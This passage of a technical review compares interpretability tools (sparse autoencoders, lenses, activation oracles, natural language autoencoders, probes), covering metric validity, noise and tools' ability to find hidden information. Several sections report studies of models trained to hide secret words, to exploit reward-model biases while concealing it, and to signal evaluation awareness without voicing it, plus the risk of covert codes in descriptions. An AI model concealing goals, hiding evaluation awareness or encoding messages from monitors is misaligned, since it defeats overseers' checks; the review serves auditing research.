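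If a partly random dictionary can score nearly as well as a trained one, the score is not enough to establish that the trained dictionary has found the model's features. The trained latents may still be meaningful, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs. Chanin's results support this narrower reading. He tested a dictionary with entirely random weights and a matching L0, and it scored well below a trained one on all six metrics. For example, it scored 0.694 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.790 for the trained dictionary.

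The choice of comparison matters for positive results too. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that SAE latents separate concepts better than the model's own neurons and allow more precise control when partly suppressed. This is evidence that latents are more useful than neurons, but showing that the advantage comes from learned features would also require comparing the latents with those from a frozen dictionary.

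### Language models with random weights

Another check randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used each trained model, the same model before training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they also fed a trained model random noise in place of word vectors.

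Each latent was scored by highlighting words in a text and asking a language model whether the highlighting fitted the latent's description. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also often similar between trained and random versions. Random models scored relatively low only at the smaller sizes.

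Random networks probably do well here because, as with probes, their activations still identify the words, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread equally over eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties, but in random models it stayed lower and did not rise with depth.

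Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier results that limit how far their conclusion extends. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automated interpretation did separate trained from random models with only one layer. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may differ because useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare, as particular words are. They claim only that the average interpretation score does not show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, not that SAEs find nothing more.

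### Rerun noise

Many papers on SAE design report small improvements on these metrics. In a May 2026 audit, Chanin measured how large an improvement has to be before it means anything. He ran each SAEBench test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated the standard deviation s of the scores. If someone runs a test once on each of two SAEs, the smallest difference that counts as reliable at the 95% level is

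minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from five runs. The last column applies the rule to a new design with a reported gain of 0.02.

| Metric | Mean score | Minimum reliable difference | Is a gain of 0.02 reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | Yes |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 | Yes |
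| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | Yes |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | No |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | No |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 | No |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 | No |

Repeating the test lowers the minimum reliable difference. With S runs of each SAE, it is t × s × √(2/S), where t depends on the number of runs, or about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. (The paper reports 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from its formula.) For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009, so a gain of 0.02 is borderline with three runs and reliable with five.

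A "yes" in the table means only that these two SAEs probably differ on that test. It does not show that one design is better, because retraining the same design produces a different SAE. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the trained SAE's score on sparse probing with one latent had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three seeds, almost three times the rerun noise that Chanin measured.

### Metrics that fall with training or disagree with the truth

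A useful metric should generally improve as an SAE trains. Chanin saved two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs at 28 points during training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretation improved, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more latents. For the two BatchTopK SAEs, SCR fell even at its usual setting of 10 latents.

Chanin then tested how well sparse probing, TPP and SCR scores track the true quality of 35 SAEs trained on data from SynthSAEBench. He measured true quality by pairing each SAE's latents with known features and averaging the cosine similarities. The table gives the rank correlation between this quality and each score. Sparse probing has two rows because he tested it separately on single features and on combinations of features.

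| Metric | Fewest latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (1 or 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality fairly well, but with 16 latents nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, which makes good dictionaries hard to tell apart. TPP scores at the usual setting are unrelated to quality. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, except that a perfect dictionary, built from the known features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better dictionaries tended to get worse SCR scores. Chanin recommends dropping both TPP and SCR, which seems justified.

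This check could not include automated interpretation or RAVEL, because artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words and there is no language model to edit. The validity of these two metrics is therefore less certain than their low noise between reruns might suggest.

### Telling similar dictionaries apart

In practice, most comparisons are between similar designs. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka versions with three seeds each, then divided the variation in each score into differences between versions, differences between seeds, and fluctuations during training. He counted a metric as informative if differences between versions accounted for more than 20% of the total variation, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

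Only seven of 34 metrics passed. Four were basic measures: explained variance, squared error, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. For these three, the version accounted for 25–27% of the variation. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5% and the training seed for 71%.

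Reconstruction distinguishes similar dictionaries most reliably, but in the artificial tests, good reconstruction did not guarantee good features. Of these metrics, sae-probes best combines low noise with a plausible link to feature quality, although Chanin validated an artificial version of sparse probing, not the 113 language tasks in sae-probes.

### Latents that match a feature but stay inactive

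Recovery scores compare a feature with a latent's decoder direction, but the encoder determines whether the latent is active when the feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used a toy model that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions to test how often a latent matches a feature's direction but does not activate when the feature is present. He counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. He then presented the feature alone 500 times and called the match causally inert if the latent was never active, since removing an inactive latent cannot affect the output.

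| SAE | Features recovered | Recovered but inert |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained, k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Deliberately poor, k = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 |

The two inert matches in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999. The toy model had stored some features as opposite pairs, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A latent with direction (1, 0) has an absolute similarity of 1 with both, but its encoder passes only positive scores, so it activates only for the first feature. Subtracting the latent's direction can still steer the model towards the second feature.

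Taking the absolute value causes this error. Korznikov and colleagues' recovery measure keeps the sign, so the latent would not count as a match for the opposite feature. But keeping the sign does not solve the problem in general, because a latent in the poor SAE can have the right direction and sign and still be inactive when other latents fill the top k places. Absorption similarly stops a latent from activating on some of the cases it should detect.

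Bal claims in his abstract that up to 77% of recovered features in a poor SAE are inert, but his results do not support this. In an earlier run, 17 of the 22 closest matches were inert, but only one of those 17 met the 0.90 threshold for recovery. He also tested a public SAE for GPT-2-small with 83 concepts. Seven concepts had a close match, and one of those matches was inert, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models. Checking for inert features is still worthwhile because it only requires running the encoder on examples of the concept.

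### A protocol for testing a dictionary

The following steps would support a claim that a new SAE design finds more meaningful features than an existing one:

1. Train both designs on artificial data with known features. Report how well the directions match, keeping the sign, and whether each latent is active when its feature is.
2. Train both designs on the language model with at least three seeds each, using the same data and the same L0.
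3. Train the three frozen baselines under the same conditions. Compare each metric separately, paying most attention to the baseline that randomises the part of the SAE the metric uses. One SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours on a single A100 GPU, so two designs and their six baselines, with three seeds each, would take about 290 hours.
4. Train an SAE on the same language model with random weights. If its interpretation scores are similar, compare how widely the latents' activity is spread over tokens.
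5. Report explained variance, sae-probes and the overall RAVEL score, and leave out SCR and TPP. Rerun each test about five times, and claim an improvement only if it exceeds both the rerun noise and the variation between training seeds.
6. Before relying on a particular latent, measure how often it is active on new examples with and without the concept. Then intervene on it, with random latents as a control.

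As with probe directions, a null result is weak evidence. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that other latents or tokens may carry the same information, so a researcher who finds no effect should also remove groups of related latents across all relevant tokens and try steering in both directions.

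## Describing activations in natural language

A probe gives a score, and a sparse autoencoder gives a list of active latents that someone has to label. Other tools turn an activation into words directly. The simplest tools rank the words in the model's vocabulary. Newer ones use a second language model, called an activation verbaliser, to write sentences. Sentences are easier to read than scores, but a language model can write a plausible description even if it extracts little information from the activation.

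### Reading an activation as single words

A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final activation by a matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies W_U to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works only if the earlier layer represents words along the same directions as the final one, and early layers often don't.

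Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change to an activation affects the final activations at that token and all later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix J. The score for each word comes from

W_U × norm(Jh)

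where h is the activation and norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output. Suppose a layer stores "rabbit" along (0, 1), later layers move it to (1, 0), and the row of W_U for "rabbit" is (1, 0). Leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens gives the activation (0, 2) a score of 0 for "rabbit". J swaps the two dimensions, so the Jacobian lens gives it a score of 2.

On a single prompt, J would reflect how the model happens to use a concept there. The average over prompts reflects which words an activation tends to make the model output, now or later, so the lens can find concepts that the model never outputs. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

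Because each word has its own direction, Gurnee and colleagues could also edit activations. They swapped an activation's values along the directions for two words, left the rest unchanged, and checked whether the model behaved as if one concept had replaced the other. They also suppressed the word directions as a group. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, which suggests that it uses the information the lens extracts.

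The lens is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next token. It outputs only single tokens, so "black hole" appears as "black". In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) have the model complete these fragments into phrases. They then compare the model's representation of each phrase with the original activation. They tested this on 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept without naming it. Starting from the Jacobian lens, the method ranked the right phrase in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts, averaged over five models. When they added the right phrase to the candidates, success rose to at least 80% on every model, so the main difficulty is proposing the phrase. Because the model uses the prompt as well as the lens output to propose phrases, only the comparison step is evidence about the activation.

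### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study, the target model. The user runs the target model on some text and saves its activations. The user then gives the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Near the start of the oracle's network, a program adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

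h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the saved activation v is (0, 20). The program rescales v to the length of h, giving (0, 5), and adds it to h to get (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the saved activation but not its length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions the target model had received, such as what tone to use;
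- yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations, which needs no labels.

The source text usually contains the answers to such questions. To test whether an oracle can find something the text does not contain, Karvonen and colleagues used twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned by other researchers to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle was trained only on the original model's activations, so it could not have learned the secrets in training. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

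In another test, a Llama model followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. This test provides weaker evidence because the prompt contained the instructions in a standard encoding that a capable reader could decode. The secret-word result is good evidence that oracles can read information missing from the text, but the oracle was wrong four times out of five, so its answer to any one question is not reliable.

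### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they know how to answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training their system to reconstruct activations, as a sparse autoencoder does. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

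A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word vector and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where h is the activation rescaled to length 1, z is the description and ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. The procedure is:

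1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many texts that stop at a random token and lists what a language model would be considering at that point. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the lists. At this stage the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each new activation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from each.
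3. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser to favour descriptions with smaller errors, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original style. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

The finished autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance. In early runs without the first step, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The two parts could also learn to pass information through a private code within readable text. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. Reconstruction quality fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

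Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the reconstructor to steer the model. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in one description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The steering worked only about half the time, with the model using "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", and some of the completions were odd.

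Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning ran for a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split descriptions from four released autoencoders into separate claims and had a language model check each claim against the source text. In a second test, they gave a language model only the description and asked it about properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense.

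| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of description they take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A description can be useful overall even when most of its claims lack support. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but included three wrong names.

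Reconstruction training can reward false claims that are on the right subject. If a text concerns Korean history, naming the wrong king still helps the reconstructor find the right region of activation space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on the right subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

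Better reconstruction does not eliminate false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders with the same method, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved.

The percentages in the table do not measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. For example, a claim that the model suspects a trick could be true even if nothing in the text supports it. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls claims that do not fit the text "implausible" rather than false.

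Lek and colleagues also identify information that reconstruction does not reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the reconstructor's best guess does not improve. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" tells the reconstructor that the activation points right. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information, with less growth in unsupported claims and fewer writing faults. It still does not reward truth directly, so a false detail can be rewarded if it helps remove the noise.

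### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

A common test of a description is whether it is enough to identify its activation among a set of others. If the others come from unrelated conversations, a description that names the right topic may pass even if every other detail is wrong.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared this test with a harder one, using one released autoencoder. In both tests, the reconstructor turned competing descriptions into activations, which were then compared with the real activation. The right description came closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with fluent copies of itself in which one claim had been made false. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the second result is not clearly better than the 50% expected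 by chance.

The harder test treats the verbaliser's own description as true, although Lek and colleagues' results suggest that it already contained false claims. The test therefore measures whether adding another false claim makes the fit worse. Even so, a perfect score at identifying activations is no evidence that the details of a description are right.

### Answers that do not come from the activation

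A verbaliser can answer correctly without revealing anything hidden in the model, because it may only repeat what a reader could work out from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of whether descriptions recover known information.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a test in which the oracle receives activations from the same tokens preceded by different text. If its answers change appropriately, the oracle must be using more than the tokens' identity. However, the answers may still contain only information that someone could get by reading the earlier text.

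Comparing two models on the same text removes this advantage, because the text cannot explain a difference between their activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from a fine-tuned model's activation on the same prompt, then had a released verbaliser describe the difference. For most of the models trained to hide a secret word, the descriptions named the word, even when the activations came from tokens before the user's message.

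The wording of a question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. An open description avoids this problem because the verbaliser receives no suggested answer.

Descriptions may also draw on the verbaliser's own knowledge. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had also learned to exploit those biases and hide that it did so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of this behaviour without access to the training data. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned from the same documents. The activations probably contributed something,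 because an autoencoder at a later layer did not mention reward models. Starting the verbaliser from the unaltered model would be a cleaner test.

These doubts matter most when nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, using descriptions of its activations at 50 tokens from each transcript. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the signs became less common, or no more common. However, a person reading the prompts would probably also have found the original ones more like tests.

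In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. The symbol's presence or absence gave each conversation a label, which they tried to predict from earlier activations. Linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles all failed to beat chance consistently. The researchers built every tool on the original model, so changes from the fine-tuning may explain part of the failure. They did not test natural language autoencoders.

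### Blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a model with a secret was a poor way to teach it to detect that secret. They tested versions of Qwen3-8B that hid one of five words. The table shows results for models trained only on a word game, in which they gave hints about the word without saying it.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered | Word or a close clue recovered |
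|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Probes could still decode the hidden word inside the oracles that failed to name it. The oracles probably learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present throughout training, while the correct answers almost never mentioned the word. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret.

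If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent. A verbaliser trained on the original model is a good starting point for auditing a fine-tuned version. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that released autoencoders reconstructed the activations of lightly fine-tuned models nearly as well as those of the original models, except for the largest model they tried.

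### How confident to be in an answer

An oracle's answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence, testing four oracles on the secret-word game with 20 possible words.

Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. One oracle gave 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, and its ratings were higher on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and measuring the share of samples that agreed on the most common answer worked much better. That share was 75% for the same right answer and 10% for the wrong one. This was the best-calibrated method for free-form answers, and five known secret words were enough to tune how random the samples should be.

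If the auditor can list the possible answers, scoring each one directly works even better. This more than doubled accuracy on one oracle, and on all four oracles, its confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. In a free answer, general words such as "secret" can be more probable than the word the auditor wants. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.30, "blue" 0.20, "moon" 0.04, and the other 18 listed words 0.01 together. Its most likely free answer is "secret", which is useless to the auditor. Scoring only the listed words excludes "secret" and gives "blue" a probability of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8.

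Part of the gain comes from the list itself, which rules out nearly every wrong answer. The method has to choose a listed word even if the real secret is not on the list, and it computes its confidence as if the list were complete. Results also depend heavily on the layer. One oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% with activations from the middle. An auditor needs some models with known secrets to find out which layer works best.

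### Checks before believing a description

Suppose a verbaliser's description of an activation includes the claim that the model thinks the user is lying. Before relying on it, a reader should:

1. **Check the details against the text.** Discard contradicted claims, and give more weight to themes than to names or quotations.
2. **Ask a reader without the activation.** Give a language model the full text and the same question. If it reaches the same answer, the description is no evidence of anything hidden.
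3. **Change the activation and keep the question.** Try activations from an honest user's conversation and from unrelated text. The claim should disappear.
4. **Repeat the reading.** Sample several descriptions, include neighbouring tokens and, with an oracle, reword the question. Count how often the claim returns.
5. **Score specific alternatives.** Compare "the user is lying" with "the user is mistaken" and "the user is joking", and vary their order.
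6. **Test the verbaliser on known cases.** Measure how often it reports suspicion when the model is known to have it, and how often it does so otherwise.
7. **Look for evidence from another method.** Steer with the direction obtained by editing the claim, using random directions as a control, or look for a cause in the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed several of these steps when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt's one obvious cue, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts with different languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they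 found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

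## Choosing between probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalisers

The choice of tool depends mainly on whether the user can already name the concept they are looking for. A team that can name it and label examples can train a probe. If the team knows only that a model behaves oddly, it can use a sparse autoencoder or a verbaliser to propose concepts. The best evidence for choosing between the three tools comes from studies that ran several of them on the same task.

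### Detecting a known concept

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The ordinary probes read the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes read only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The sae-probes metric, which Chanin found to be the most reliable test of a dictionary, uses the same tasks.

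To keep the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best validation score and tests it once. They measured whether adding SAE probes to logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, including small neural networks, improved the test AUROC. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUROC fell slightly.

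SAE probes might still help in harder conditions, where a small set of clean concepts could keep a probe from fitting noise. Kantamneni and colleagues tried four:

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
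| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with new languages, altered names or harder examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

The study compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression under label noise and distribution shift, because the validation data would have misled the practitioner in those settings.

A latent for mentions of living rooms failed under a distribution shift from English to French. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the sentences were translated, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its label did not indicate that it worked only in some languages.

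Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues showed weak baselines may explain. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes took each latent's maximum over the whole text and the ordinary probes still read one token. Adding ordinary probes with attention, which also read the whole text, cut it to 8.7%.

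Monitoring for rare misbehaviour is harder still, with thousands of negative examples and only a few positives. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, earlier studies with little data, including Tillman and Mossing's 2025 work on prompts and SAEs for monitoring, either reduced both classes equally or used a milder imbalance, with about 5% positives. Those studies therefore don't show which tool is best with one to ten positives.

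In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar comparison for harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals). The test prompts came from other datasets, used other jailbreaks, and included harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

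Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap with linear probes.

### Why a dictionary can lose what a probe keeps

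A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct as much of the activation as possible, whereas a probe is trained to predict a label. A property that matters a lot for predicting the label may account for very little of the activation.

Suppose an activation has two independent numbers. The first depends on the topic and has a variance of 9. The second is 0.2 for harmful requests and −0.2 for harmless ones, which are equally common, so its variance is 0.04. A dictionary that captures only the first number explains 9/9.04 = 99.6% of the variance, but the second number is the same in all its reconstructions. No probe on the reconstructions can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests better than chance, even though a probe on the original activations can separate them perfectly.

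Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found signs of such a loss. Probes trained on the SAE's full reconstructions did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the activations. This result is better evidence about the dictionary than the tests with one or 20 latents, because even a perfect dictionary might not make a probe on a few latents generalise better. Sam Marks, who has used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers, raised this objection in a discussion of the post. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case a few latents would not be enough.

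### Changing behaviour

For steering, the main comparison is a benchmark of 500 concepts by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. They then steered two Gemma 2 models, and another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

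score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore scores zero if it makes the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge but the reply no longer makes sense. The benchmark also tests how well methods detect the same concepts.

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
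| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent that the concept was named after | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Some of the SAEs' poor results come from bad labels. If a label misdescribes its latent, the benchmark tests the latent on the wrong concept. Choosing latents with the training examples instead of the labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, although word counts did about as well. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

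In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) narrowed the steering gap by choosing latents differently. They matched latents from Gemma-2-9B to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, the steering scores were about as high as the LoRA scores in *AxBench*. Prompting still scored higher overall, though SAE steering came close to it at including the concept.

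This is good evidence that *AxBench* underestimated what well-chosen latents can do, but weaker evidence that SAEs match fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their scores with LoRA's published scores on different concepts. Their method keeps only concepts for which the dictionary has a good latent, and someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not have one. Their concepts were also simpler than those from *AxBench*, and prompting scored higher on them too.

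Prompting is the obvious first choice for changing a model's behaviour in practice, followed by fine-tuning. Steering is more useful for testing what a direction does, with the controls described earlier. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of controlled damage to the model.

### Discovering an unknown concept

Detection and steering both start from a concept that the user supplies. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better suited to tasks that aim to find the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. A familiar concept still counts as unknown if the researcher did not know it was the relevant one.

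Part of their argument is that a latent's errors matter more for detection than for finding hypotheses. If a latent for surprise misses a third of surprising headlines, a detector built on it misses them too. A researcher looking for hypotheses only needs to notice that surprise might matter, and can then label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether surprising ones get more clicks, without the latent.

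Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on text embeddings, picked the latents that predicted an outcome and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. The same approach showed that people comparing chatbot replies often preferred toxic ones and tended to reject those that stressed environmental sustainability. These results show that SAEs can find patterns in datasets, but not that the latents match the units a language model computes with.

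SAEs have also exposed faults in the datasets used to train probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for full stops distinguished human from ChatGPT texts in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often in a space. However, when an ordinary probe was run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, its highest-scoring tokens also pointed to punctuation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used SAE probes to find formatting differences in their own data, and corrected them before comparing the methods. They note that the correction slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting.

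Auditing a model for hidden goals is closer to what safety researchers want, but the advantage of SAEs is less clear there. Marks reports that semantic search over the training data was a good baseline in his team's auditing game, where researchers search for a hidden objective. Only auditors who have the training data can use this method.

Few studies have compared verbalisers with the other tools on the same task. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles beat earlier methods at finding secret words, but neither oracles nor probes worked reliably on Donnelly and colleagues' test for hidden awareness of being evaluated. Neither result shows whether a verbaliser or an SAE is better for proposing unknown concepts.

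The choice may depend on how much compute each method needs. An SAE can scan thousands of texts and rank its latents by how well they predict a behaviour. A natural language autoencoder has to write a long description of every activation, so it is better suited to examining a few suspicious moments. Its descriptions also contain invented details, and Denamganaï points out that its training doesn't reward it for ruling out rival descriptions, so an auditor should treat them as suggestions.

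### How much to expect from sparse autoencoders

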